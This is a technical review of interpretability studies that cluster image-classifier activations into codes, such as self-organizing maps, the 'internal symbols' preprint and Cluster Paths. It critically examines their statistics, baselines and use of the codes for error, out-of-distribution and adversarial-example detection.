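But units can be used unevenly even when the activations don't form separate groups. A bell curve has a single peak and no gaps, yet the best division of it into four k-means clusters puts about 34% of the points in each inner cluster and 16% in each outer one. Self-organizing maps also tend to produce uneven counts, because they give crowded regions more units but not enough to equalise them. The most-used units may therefore mark distinct patterns or just the crowded middle of one continuous distribution.

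Doshi and Konkle treated a deep network's activations as a smooth surface and used a self-organizing map to lay it out in two dimensions. On the map, animate things separated from inanimate ones and large objects from small ones, and regions selective for faces and for scenes emerged. Doshi and Konkle offer this result as support for an alternative to the view that such regions in the human brain are distinct modules. A map can therefore have meaningful regions even when the activations vary continuously.

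### Distance to the centre of a class

The study's most informative result comes from comparing the map with class labels. Lee and Vijayan measured how far images of a class land from the centre of that class on the map. This measure doesn't need one unit per class, and it uses the map's arrangement, in which neighbouring units have similar weights. Purity would have been awkward because, with 400 units, at most 400 classes can be the majority in a unit. If the 50,000 images cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes evenly, even perfect grouping could reach a purity of only 0.40.

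Images of the same class landed closer together in deep layers than in early ones. This also held for images that Lee and Vijayan had not used to train the maps, so the pattern does not depend on particular training images. They show the result only in plots, and only for the two ResNets.

The method doesn't force this outcome, since the map receives no labels and the images of a class could have been as scattered in the last block as in the first. The result also agrees with a 2016 study, cited in Lee's earlier work, in which Alain and Bengio found that simple linear classifiers separate the classes more easily the closer a layer is to the output. However, both results are possible even if the activations don't form separate groups.

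It is harder to tell how much class information the distances represent, because the study includes neither a shuffled-label baseline nor an untrained network. If the images were spread evenly over a grid of 20 by 20 units, randomly labelled images would lie about 7.6 steps from the centre of their class on average. Random classes would also look compact on a map where most images crowd into one corner. Grid distances also distort the distances between activation vectors, because a flat map of a space with thousands of dimensions has to fold, which can place similar vectors far apart.

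Misclassified images were spread more widely around the class centre. This would be informative in early layers, where the class is not yet decided, but it is less surprising close to the output. If the network misclassifies a wolf as a husky, its last activations must favour "husky", so the image will probably land among huskies and far from the other wolves. The result shows a correlation between the codes and the network's predictions, but Lee and Vijayan did not test whether moving an image from one code to another inside the network changed the answer.

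### Why early codes might look alike

The codes of early layers resembled one another more than those of deep layers. This result was not guaranteed either, but the summary statistics may partly explain it. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a channel's mean averages 3,136 numbers (56 by 56 locations) in ResNet18's first block and 49 (7 by 7) in its last. If the locations were independent, averaging would reduce the variation between images by a factor of 56 in the first block and 7 in the last. Neighbouring locations are far from independent, so the real difference is smaller, but in the same direction. The centre of mass has a similar problem, because an edge detector responds all over most photographs, which puts its centre near the middle.

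A centre of mass can take values from 0 to 55 on a large map, while a mean activation may stay below 1. Unless the researcher rescales these statistics first, position will dominate the distances, especially in early layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes an extreme case in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes data that vary in many directions appear to vary in only one.

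An earlier paper by one of the authors, *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks* (Lee, 2019), reported different results. Lee kept a library of activation patterns for each layer, added any pattern that differed enough from those already stored, and used the library to predict the network's answers on new images. The input was every activation in the layer instead of four statistics per channel. Early layers were more varied than later ones in a small network for handwritten digits, but in a ResNet44 the first block was the most uniform.

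### Compression followed by expansion

Lee and Vijayan interpret their results to mean that early layers compress their inputs into similar codes, which deep layers then expand into diverse ones. Studies of intrinsic dimension appear to find the reverse.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary locally. Points along a curved wire in three-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of 1. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured intrinsic dimension in two networks, one trained on pictures of clothing and the other on CIFAR-10. Initial layers raised the dimension and final layers lowered it. Replacing negative sums with zero caused part of the rise, multiplying the dimension by about 1.16 on average. According to *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024), ImageNet classifiers typically show the same rise and fall,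 and the highest dimension a network reaches correlates strongly with the dimension of the raw data. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) found the same pattern in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using three estimators on samples of 500 images.

The two accounts can both be true, because dimension and closeness are different properties. One of the three estimators, TWO-NN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, then

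$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>m\right)=m^{-d}\quad\text{for } m\ge 1$$

The probability that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 1/2 in one dimension and about 1/1,000 in ten. If a layer shrinks all distances to a tenth, every ratio stays the same, and so does the estimated dimension. Early activations can therefore lie close together and still vary in many directions. Intrinsic dimension is compatible with Lee and Vijayan's sequence, but it rules out a common reading of "compression", that early layers reduce the number of ways in which images differ.

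The cause of the early rise in dimension is uncertain. The 2026 study notes that the peak is consistent with ratios close to 1 inflating the estimate. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* attributes such rises to estimating a smooth surface from a limited set of points, and on its synthetic data the dimension fell steadily with depth. *Prune and distill* (2022), which found a rise and fall along the visual areas of the rat brain, cites a conjecture that the early rise in networks comes from discarding brightness and contrast. If these two properties dominate early activations, they could also make early codes look alike, because most other differences between pictures would be small by comparison.

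### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Lee and Vijayan created such inputs with projected gradient descent and followed the effect of the change through the layers. The method repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the network's error $L$:

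$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.

Their telescope hypothesis links this to the sequence of compression and expansion. If early layers give different images similar codes, a small change may turn one image's code into another's. Later layers then expand the difference until the answer changes.

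The argument is plausible but weak as it stands. A successful attack changes the network's answer with a small change in the pixels, so the effect of that change has to grow somewhere in the network, whether or not early layers compress anything. Random noise of the same size is a useful comparison because it shows how much a change grows when it wasn't chosen to fool the network.

Compression also affects the attack. Suppose two images lie 10 units apart and an attack moves one of them by 1. If a layer shrinks all distances to a tenth, the images end up 1 unit apart and the attack's movement becomes 0.1, which is still a tenth of the gap. Compression makes the network more vulnerable only if it shrinks the differences between classes more than it shrinks the attack, and similar early codes alone do not establish that.

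A researcher could test the hypothesis directly by training networks that differ only in how similar their early codes are, and then measuring how large a change each one withstands. The four networks in the study cannot replace this experiment because they differ in depth, width and the connections between layers all at once.

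## Internal symbols extracted from object regions

In the preprint *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning* (June 2024, revised November 2024), Lee and Vijayan used the same four networks as in their self-organizing map study. They took activation vectors only from the part of each image that contains the object, clustered them, and used the clusters to predict the class of new images.

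The preprint calls the codes "symbols". A symbol is a recurring pattern linked to the network's decisions, whether or not a person could recognise what it stands for. Lee and Vijayan use the word "concept" only for patterns that people recognise.

### Symbols and residuals

The June version starts from a simple model of a hidden layer:

$$H_i=S_i+\epsilon$$

$H_i$ is the layer's response, $S_i$ is a symbol, and $\epsilon$ is the residual, the part of the response that the symbol doesn't explain. Lee and Vijayan assume that a symbol is spread across a layer's channels and tied to a particular place in the image, and that there are far fewer symbols than possible responses. Each response's symbol is the one that leaves the smallest residual. K-means assigns vectors to cluster centres by the same rule, so clustering is a natural way to look for symbols.

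The equation holds for any data. The vector (7, 3) can be written as the symbol (6, 4) plus a residual of (1, −1), or as the symbol (0, 0) plus a residual of (7, 3). The model is informative about the network only if the residuals are small compared with the distances between symbols, or if they do not affect later layers. The preprint tests the symbols mainly by how well they match class labels, but a code can match a class well even when its residuals are large.

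### Finding the object in the picture

The images came from Mixed_13, a subset of ImageNet with 78 classes in 13 groups of six, such as six breeds of dog and six kinds of truck. Lee and Vijayan used 200 training images per class, 15,600 in all. ImageNet gives each image a class label but doesn't mark the object's position for this purpose, so they needed a way to find it. They used a procedure from an earlier paper, Lee and Vijayan (2023), in *Having Second Thoughts?*, which they had designed to catch a classifier's mistakes:

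1. The network classifies the whole image. Its prediction, for example "lion", becomes a text prompt.
2. Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a description in words, draws a box around the lion.
3. The procedure enlarges the box in steps to include more background, which gives five candidate boxes.
4. The network classifies the contents of each box. If at least one of the five answers is "lion", the box counts as an object region. Otherwise the procedure discards it.

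For the clustering, Lee and Vijayan kept only images that the network had classified correctly. Some of these had no confirmed region and others had several.

This selection favours images that are easy to classify. In a stricter version of the procedure, which blanked out everything except the object, Lee and Vijayan found that ResNet18's two predictions agreed on 70.7% of Mixed_13 images and VGG19's on 68.2%. The boxes in the symbols study keep some background, and the networks repeat more of their correct predictions on them, so fewer images are dropped. The remaining images are still ones that the network classified correctly both times, so their codes probably match classes more closely than the codes of a random sample would. The selection also depends on the network, so differences between networks may partly reflect different sets of images.

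A more serious problem is that the original study needed the true labels to find the object regions in its test images. Lee and Vijayan (2025) therefore took codes from whole test images when they reused the method in *Two out of Three (ToT)*. If a photograph labelled "ambulance" also shows a jeep, a box drawn for the word "ambulance" excludes most of the jeep, so the label determines which object the codes describe. The network does not have the label when it classifies the full picture.

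### Nine vectors per region

A large object covers more locations in a layer than a small one. To get the same number of vectors from each, Lee and Vijayan used region-of-interest pooling, an operation from object detection. It divides each object's region into a 3 by 3 grid and, in its standard form, keeps the largest value of each channel in each cell. The values of all channels in one cell make up an activation vector, so each region yields nine vectors. In the last block of ResNet18, each vector has 512 numbers.

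These vectors describe different things at different depths. In ResNet18's first block, a box 96 pixels wide covers 24 by 24 of the 56 by 56 locations, so each cell of the grid pools 64 of them. If an edge detector responds at the top of a cell and a colour detector at the bottom, the pooled vector shows both as strong, even though no single location had that combination. In the last block, the same box covers only about 3 by 3 locations, so pooling changes little. But each location there depends on a large part of the picture, so the background that the box was supposed to exclude can still affect codes from late layers.

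Many vectors had only low values, which led the algorithm to treat a vector of zeros as the most prominent centre. Lee and Vijayan therefore removed vectors whose values all fell below the layer's mean. Each layer would have had 140,400 vectors if every image had supplied one region and no vectors had been removed. The actual number differed because the procedure dropped some images and found several regions in others.

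### What UMAP does to distances and density

Lee and Vijayan did not cluster these vectors directly. They first used UMAP to reduce each one to three numbers. UMAP tries to keep neighbours together and gives much less weight to how far apart things are. It finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of every vector (50 in this study) and gives each neighbour a weight:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\Big),\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=\log_2 k$$

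The distance from vector $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is $d_{ij}$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each vector so that the weights add up to the required total, about 5.6 for 50 neighbours. It then arranges the points in three dimensions so that pairs with high weights lie close together and other pairs lie further apart.

The separate scales remove most differences in density. If a vector in a sparse region has neighbours that are all exactly ten times as far away as those of a vector in a crowded region, its $d_{ij}-\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are also ten times as large, so its weights are the same. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally tight on the map.

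UMAP loses most information about long distances as well. A vector that isn't among another's 50 nearest neighbours gets no weight from it, however far away it is, so the width of a gap on the map is a poor guide to its width in the layer. UMAP also pushes non-neighbours apart, which can create gaps in data that were continuous.

The nearest centre in three dimensions may not be the one that leaves the smallest residual across the layer's 512 channels. Each centre also has only three numbers, so the layer could not produce it as a response. To obtain a symbol in the sense of the equation, a researcher would have to go back to the original vectors and average the members of each cluster.

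*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) applied UMAP to the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. It reports some clusters, but they depended heavily on the layer and the chosen parameters and formed no consistent pattern. This is a reason to vary the layer and parameters, but not evidence against these particular clusters, because radio signals are very different from photographs. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), a study of how image networks respond to unfamiliar pictures, uses UMAP only for illustration and takes its measurements directly from the layers' activations.

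UMAP's distortions don't undermine predictions about new images. Lee and Vijayan gave UMAP no class labels, so if codes from the map predict the classes of new images, the activations must have contained information about class. The map cannot establish how many separate groups a layer contains, or whether it contains any.

### A number of codes that reaches its limit

To choose the number of clusters, Lee and Vijayan used X-means, which Pelleg and Moore (2000), in *X-Means*, had introduced as an extension of k-means. The algorithm tries to split each cluster in two and keeps the split if it improves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

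$$\text{BIC}=\ln L-\frac{p}{2}\ln n$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the data under the clusters, $p$ the number of values that describe the clusters, and $n$ the number of points. More clusters always allow a better fit, so the second term is a penalty meant to stop the splitting when the improvement becomes too small. In their experiments for *Learning the K in K-Means*, Hamerly and Elkan (2003) found this penalty too weak.

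X-means also assumes that clusters are round and equally wide, so it handles other shapes poorly. In the earlier example, a thousand points were spread evenly along a line. If that line is in three-dimensional space, cutting it in half reduces the variance within each cluster to a quarter. Under the usual formula, this raises the log-likelihood by about 1,386, while the four extra values that describe a second cluster add a penalty of only about 14. Each half is also a line, so X-means splits it for the same reason. It continues until the pieces are very short or the algorithm reaches its limit, although the line contains no groups.

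Lee and Vijayan set the limit at 1,000 clusters. They report the following numbers of codes, where a layer means the output of one of a network's four blocks or, for VGG19, one of its last four pooling layers:

| Layer | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 967 | 837 | 895 |
| 2 | 940 | 992 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

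Ten of the sixteen values are at the limit, and X-means might have kept splitting without it. Like the 400 units of the self-organizing map, the limit guarantees a finite number of codes, so the table is not evidence that the vocabulary is finite, as Lee and Vijayan had assumed. They say they did not raise the limit because many codes, especially in layer 4, went with the same classes and could be merged. This is a sensible practical reason, but it also means that even 1,000 is not a natural size for the set of symbols in these layers.

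The two versions of the preprint interpret the table in opposite ways. According to the June version, the activation vectors become more alike in deeper layers, and according to the November version they become less alike. The later reading is more natural, because varied vectors usually need more clusters, and it agrees with the earlier finding on self-organizing maps that deep codes are more diverse. The table is weak support for either reading, because it can't show any difference between layers 3 and 4, and because each layer has its own UMAP map, so cluster sizes can't be compared across layers.

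### From counts to a predicted class

Lee and Vijayan then filled a table of counts, which they call a correlation map, with a row for each code and a column for each class label. Each vector in a region adds one to the row for its code, in the column for the region's class. For example, if a lion region has four vectors in code 17 and five in code 208, it adds 4 to row 17 and 5 to row 208 in the "lion" column. Some codes occurred with many classes and others with only a few. Class-specific codes were rare in early layers and more common in late ones.

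To predict the class of a new region, they turned each row of the table into probabilities with the softmax function. With $CM(i,j)$ for the count of code $i$ with class $j$,

$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{CM(i,j)}}{\sum_{n=1}^{78}e^{CM(i,n)}}$$

They averaged these values over the region's nine codes and chose the class with the highest average.

Softmax is a common last step in a classifier, where it turns scores into probabilities. Applied to raw counts, it gives strange results. Suppose a code occurred 12 times with goldfish, 10 times with tench (another fish in the set) and never with any other class. The natural estimate for goldfish is the proportion, $12/22\approx0.55$. The softmax gives

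$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12}+e^{10}+76}\approx0.88$$

where 76 comes from the other classes, each of which contributes $e^0=1$. The softmax depends on the difference between counts and ignores their ratio:

| Goldfish count | Tench count | Proportion for goldfish | Softmax for goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 24 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 112 | 110 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

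Doubling the number of training images would therefore make the same codes seem to be stronger evidence for the class. A class that supplies several regions per picture, such as goldfish in a tank, also gains an advantage that grows exponentially with the extra counts. One benefit, shown in the last row, is that a code that occurred only once has almost no influence on the prediction, whereas under the plain proportion it would count as certain evidence.

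Averaging softmax values instead of proportions can change the predicted class. Suppose six of a region's codes each occurred 12 times with goldfish and 10 times with tench, and the other three each occurred 22 times, always with tench. The average of the proportions favours tench, by 0.64 to 0.36. The average of the softmax values favours goldfish, by 0.59 to 0.41, because softmax turns the six slight preferences for goldfish into strong ones. This mistake doesn't suggest that the reported accuracies are too high, since Lee and Vijayan measured them on new images, and a better rule might well achieve higher accuracy with the same codes. But the values of $P(i,j)$ aren't reliable probabilities, which affects the confidence scores that the study calculates from them.

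### How much the codes reveal about the class

In the June version, look-up predictions from layer 4 were right for around 80% of test regions in all four networks, and accuracy was much lower in earlier layers. The November version varied the number of clusters from 500 to 2,500. For ResNet18, accuracy was about 0.22 in layer 1 and between 0.78 and 0.82 in layer 4. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1/78, about 0.013.

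Layer 4 clearly does more than separate broad kinds of object. If its codes identified only the group, a guess among the group's six classes would be right one time in six, or 0.17. An accuracy of 0.80 requires codes that usually distinguish a Chihuahua from a Pekinese. Accuracy hardly changed as the number of clusters grew fivefold, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of $k$, but it also doesn't show that any particular number of codes is the right one.

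The June version says that the look-up's accuracy can't be compared directly with the network's own, because the network chooses among 1,000 classes and the look-up among 78. The 2025 paper allows a closer comparison. Lee and Vijayan removed the network's outputs for all other classes, and ResNet18 then classified 86.3% of test images correctly. Replacing its layer 4 activations with nine cluster indices therefore seems to lower accuracy by only about four to eight percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the network had to classify whole pictures while the look-up worked on regions that the true label had helped to find, and because the softmax rule probably lowered the look-up's score.

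High accuracy is expected in layer 4. In ResNet18, only an average over locations and a single weighted sum lie between this layer and the output, so the activations must already separate the classes well. It is more interesting that accuracy drops so little when one of 1,000 indices replaces 512 numbers.

The 0.22 in layer 1 is harder to interpret because neither version reports the same procedure's score on raw pixels or on an untrained network, and colour alone could separate a goldfish from a snow leopard. An untrained network would be unlikely to reach 0.80 on dog breeds, so the missing baselines matter most for the early layers.

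### Agreement with the network's own predictions

Lee and Vijayan also filled the count table with the network's predictions instead of the class labels and used it to guess the network's answers on test images. The codes predicted these answers well too, so Lee and Vijayan suggest that networks may use symbols to make decisions.

Much of this agreement would occur even if the network used nothing like the codes. If the look-up is right for 80% of a set of images and the network is right for 86% of the same set, they must agree on at least 66% of the images. Lee and Vijayan selected training images that the network had classified correctly, so its predictions for those images match the labels. If they kept the same selection for this test, the two tables contain the same counts.

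The informative cases are the images the network misclassifies, but overall accuracy combines these few with the many whose label and prediction match.

### Scores for errors and unfamiliar images

The study goes on to use the count table as a warning system. For a class $j$, the expected symbol score is the average softmax value of a region's nine codes for that class:

$$\text{ESS}_j=\frac19\sum_{i=1}^{9}P(S_i,j)$$

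A high score means that the codes usually occur with class $j$. Because the softmax pushes most values towards 0 or 1, the score is often close to the share of the nine codes whose most common class is $j$. With seven such codes, it would be about 0.78.

Lee and Vijayan calculated the score of the class that the layer 4 codes favoured. Scores were higher when the network had classified the image correctly than when it had not. They summarise the difference with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Combining the scores of all four layers separated correct from wrong cases about as well as layer 4 alone.

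Such a difference is useful only if it improves on simpler signals. A classifier already gives a probability for its answer, which also tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. The June version does not compare the codes with this probability, so it does not show whether the codes would catch errors that the probability misses.

Lee and Vijayan took their unfamiliar images from 18 classes in NINCO, a dataset of objects that don't belong to any ImageNet class. They expected the layers to fall "out of synchronization" on these images. For example, a picture of an unknown animal might produce codes typical of a lynx in layer 4 but not in layers 1 to 3. The first three layers' scores for the class chosen in layer 4 did separate unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

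However, a low score may mean either that the network never learned the object or that the object is missing from the count table, which covers only 78 of the network's 1,000 classes. Pictures from the other 922 classes would be a good control. If they also score low, the method detects absence from the table rather than unfamiliarity to the network. Grounding DINO was also given the real class names to find the objects in the NINCO images, and nobody would have those names for an unexpected image. *Cluster Paths* (2025) similarly flags images with rare sequences of codes across layers.

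### Learning 18 new classes from old codes

Lee and Vijayan used the same NINCO images to test whether the existing codes could describe new classes without retraining the network. They split the NINCO symbols at random into two halves, used one half to fill a new count table for the 18 classes, and predicted the classes of the other half. Over 100 random splits, accuracy was around 40% to 50% for all four networks. With 18 equally common classes, guessing would give about 6%.

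The codes therefore carry information about classes that were not used to form them. This fits the earlier finding by Deng and colleagues that clusters can favour categories the network was never trained on. It also suggests that many codes represent aspects of appearance, such as a kind of fur or a wing shape, rather than one ImageNet class each.

The accuracy may be somewhat too high because the table could contain codes from the same photograph as the test region. One picture can contain several regions, such as birds in the same flock, and the preprint doesn't say whether the split kept them together. A comparison with the nearest neighbour in the original activations would show whether the codes are any better for quick learning than the vectors they replace.

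### Attacked images keep their codes

For the adversarial experiment, Lee and Vijayan changed the test images with AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods that limits the change to each pixel. They had used the same attack on a similar subset of ImageNet in their 2023 paper, and it reduced the accuracy of all six networks to zero.

The combined scores of the four layers were almost the same for attacked and normal images, with an AUROC close to 0.5, even though the attacks changed the network's answers. Look-up predictions from layer 4 gave the original class about as accurately for attacked images as for normal ones. Lee and Vijayan conclude that the symbols are much more resilient than the network's final predictions.

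This resilience counts against the idea that the network uses the symbols to decide. For many attacked images, the network's answer differs from the label, yet the codes match the label. In ResNet18, everything that determines the answer passes through layer 4, so an attack that changes the answer must change the activations there. If the codes still indicate the original class, the look-up doesn't capture the change that altered the answer.

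The residual is an obvious candidate. Suppose a layer has two channels, and the network outputs "lion" when the first is stronger than the second and "lynx" otherwise. One code has its centre at (5, 4), and the nearest other centre is at (2, 8). An attack that moves a vector from (5, 4) to (4.4, 4.6) changes the output to "lynx" but leaves the vector much closer to its old centre. In the original equation, $S$ stays the same and the change in $\epsilon$ changes the output.

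Other explanations are possible. The vectors may have moved between codes that all go with lions, which the study would not have detected because it compared scores and predicted classes, not code indices. The attack may also have worked partly through the background, since the network averages over the whole layer but the codes came only from the object region, which Lee and Vijayan found with the label of the clean image. UMAP may also hide the change, because it places a new vector according to its nearest neighbours among the training vectors. The study did not intervene on activations, which would be necessary to separate these possibilities. A researcher could, for instance, replace an attacked activation with its cluster centre and check whether the original answer returns.

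Lee and Vijayan did find a way to detect the attacks, by calculating the score for the class that the network predicted instead of the class that the codes indicated. This score was much lower for attacked images. The previous result made this almost certain, because if the codes still indicate "lion" but the network now predicts "lynx", the score for "lynx" will be low. The test covered only images for which the network predicted one of the 78 classes, which left between 765 and 1,432 attacked regions per network, compared with about 4,000 normal ones. It also assumed that the attacker ignores the detector. Someone who knew about the detector could try to change the codes and the prediction together.

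### Later use and replication

In their 2025 paper, Lee and Vijayan used this mismatch between codes and answers as a defence. They combined three predictions: the network's answer for the whole image, its answer for a blurred object region, and a look-up prediction from codes in the layer before the output. The system gives an answer only when at least two of the three agree. They also replaced X-means with k-means, fixed the number of clusters at 1,000, and added a vision transformer to the four convolutional networks.

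With strong blurring, the system's final answers on attacked images were right in roughly 60% to 90% of the cases in which it gave one. This supports the earlier finding that codes retain information about the original class, without using true labels to find regions in the test images. The codes' contribution is less clear, because every final answer also needed the support of one of the other two predictions, and blurring alone can weaken an attack. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the look-up prediction on ordinary images, so there is still no figure obtained without labels to compare with the original one of about 80%.

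As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the symbols study, and the preprint doesn't link to its code. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), from another group, also estimates class probabilities from counts of how often clusters and labels occur together, but it uses a different method and doesn't repeat the experiment. The preprint specifies the UMAP settings and clustering software, but anyone repeating the study would have to decide how to choose the test regions. The study used up to 1,000 codes for 78 classes, or about 13 per class, and the same ratio would require nearly 13,000 codes for all of ImageNet. Lee and Vijayan name scale as a limitation and leave it to future work.

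## Cluster paths and peepholes as tools for auditing a network

Auditing a network means examining it after training for shortcuts, biases and unreliable answers. Two recent methods do this with clusters of activations. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, October 2025) describes an image by the sequence of codes it produces in several layers. Peepholes, developed by a group at the University of Bologna, turn each layer's codes into scores for classes or other readable properties.

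### How a path describes an image

Kroeger and Bindschaedler build paths by running k-means separately on each of several layers, with one activation vector per image. A new image's path lists the index of its nearest centre in each layer, in order. An image nearest to centre 2 in the first chosen layer, centre 5 in the next and centre 1 in the last has the path 2→5→1. Each layer's centres are numbered separately, so centre 2 in one layer is unrelated to centre 2 in another.

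The hypothesis is that if two images have the same cluster path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts. Kroeger and Bindschaedler credit PathFinder, a 2022 method by İrsoy and Alpaydın, with first showing that clustered activations can reveal informative paths through a network. Their own work adds measures of path quality and tests on several networks.

They leave out the early convolutional layers, which they regard as general feature extractors, and include the output layer. The output layer's activations are the class scores, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. A path that includes this layer therefore contains a coarse version of the answer.

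### Four measures of a set of paths

Complexity is the number of paths that could occur. It is the product of the numbers of clusters $K_l$ in the $L$ chosen layers:

$$\Omega=\prod_{l=1}^{L}K_l$$

Four layers with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters allow 24 paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler want to keep this number small because a person cannot study thousands of paths.

Weighted purity is ordinary purity with each complete path treated as a cluster, so it also tends to rise with the number of paths. Chance raises it by almost nothing when 10,000 images fall into 24 paths. But a path with a single image always has a purity of 1, so weighted purity would mean little if each path had only two or three images.

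Faithfulness measures how well the path alone predicts the network's answer. Each path becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 marking the code in each layer. With three clusters per layer, for example, 0→2→1 becomes 100 001 010. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns to predict the network's answer from these rows. The faithfulness score is the share of the forest's predictions that match the network's answers. Like a look-up prediction, this score tests whether the codes carry the information needed to predict the answer, but the forest can also learn from combinations of codes.

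Agreement compares the path of an image with the path of a slightly altered copy. It is the share of layers in which the two have the same code:

$$a(P,P')=1-\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[P_l\neq P'_l]$$

If rotating a photograph changes its path from 2→1→2→4 to 1→1→2→4, the agreement is 3/4. The minimum score depends on the number of clusters. In a layer with five clusters, two unrelated images share a code at least one time in five on average, so an agreement of 0.20 would mean that nothing of the original path remained.

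### A network that learned the colour of a patch

Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tested the method on a network with a known fault. They took the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and placed a coloured 8-by-8-pixel square at a random position in each picture. In 90% of the training images, cats had a red patch and dogs a blue one. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures correctly classified 96.5% of test images with the same patches. When the researchers randomised the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, which showed that the network relied almost entirely on the patch rather than the animal.

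They then clustered the last convolutional layer and the three layers after it, using 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. Of the 24 possible paths, three contained 9,997 of the 10,000 images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed, about 80 to 90 of each colour |

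The exceptions in this table show that the network's codes grouped images by patch colour when colour and animal conflicted. The blue path contains 52 cats but only two images without a blue patch, so at least 50 of these cats had a blue patch. The codes grouped them with the dogs. Similarly, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the red path had a red patch.

Weighted purity was 0.96 on the normal test images and 0.54 on those with random colours, almost identical to the accuracies. Both the paths and the network's answers follow the patch, so both match the class label as often as the patch does. The fall in purity therefore adds little to the fall in accuracy, which can be measured without clustering. High purity on the normal images would not have revealed the fault either, since a network that recognised cats and dogs properly would also have had pure paths. Somebody can find the shortcut from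 the paths only by looking at the images on them or counting the patch colours.

The table also shows what the output layer contributes. Dropping the last code merges the second and third paths into 1→0→0, which leaves majorities of 4,526 dogs on one path and 4,947 cats on the other. Purity falls only from 0.949 to 0.948. The hidden-layer codes already reflect the patch, but they separate only blue from the other colours, grouping red with green, cyan and the rest. Only the output layer separates red from this mixed group, probably because the network's scores were less decisive for colours that were rare in training.

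The first code also determines the next two for all 9,997 images. In this small network, the path is better described as one early division that later layers repeat than as a record of successive steps. A network that separates images more gradually across its layers would be a better test of whether following codes through several layers reveals more than clustering one of them.

Two other methods led to the same diagnosis. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) finds the training images whose activations are closest to a test image's in every layer. In the test with random colours, more than 90% of the 75 nearest neighbours of a red-patched image also had a red patch. The share was low for green, cyan and black, but those patches were rare in training, so few neighbours of the same colour were available. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the network's answer, placed almost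 all the weight on the patch in the examples with red and blue squares.

This case was easy to audit because Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew the cue and could count its colours. They also chose three clusters for the output layer after noticing a region that did not fit the rule of red for cats and blue for dogs. An auditor who doesn't know the fault would have to recognise it from pictures alone, and would have no such rule to help choose the number of clusters.

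### How much faithfulness comes from the output layer

The next experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a network that sorted them into five classes: bald, black hair, blond hair, brown hair and grey hair. The network classified 87% of test images correctly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered the output of the convolutional layers, the two hidden layers after them, and the output layer. With five clusters at each of these four places, there are 625 possible paths. The 10,000 images followed only 131 of them, and about 93% of the images followed one of the 40 most common.

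They report faithfulness with and without the output layer:

| Codes available to the random forest | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Output layer alone, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Three hidden layers alone | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 output clusters | 81% |
| All four layers, 10 output clusters | 88% |
| All four layers, 15 output clusters | About 90% |

The fairest single figure for the hidden layers is 78%, which means that three cluster indices, each between 0 and 4, are enough to predict most of the network's answers. The paper does not report how often the network gives its most common answer, so it is unclear how much better this is than always guessing that answer.

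The better-known figure of 90% depends on dividing the output layer into more clusters. K-means groups class scores by distance, but the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Scores of 9 for blond and 8 for brown are close to scores of 8 for blond and 9 for brown, although the answers differ. With only five clusters, inputs with different answers therefore end up in the same cluster. With more clusters, each covers a smaller range of scores and contains fewer different answers, and with enough clusters the output layer alone would predict nearly every answer. The rise from 81% to 90% is therefore little evidence about the hidden layers. It is also somewhat unclear which codes produced the rise, because the paper illustrates the 88% and 90% figures with a plot whose caption describes only the output layer.

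Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret the difference between 71% and 81% as what the intermediate layers add. The difference does show that the hidden codes contain information that is lost when the output is grouped into five clusters. But the output layer contains everything needed to determine the answer, so the hidden codes only make up for the coarse clustering. They are not evidence of a decision step that is not reflected in the output.

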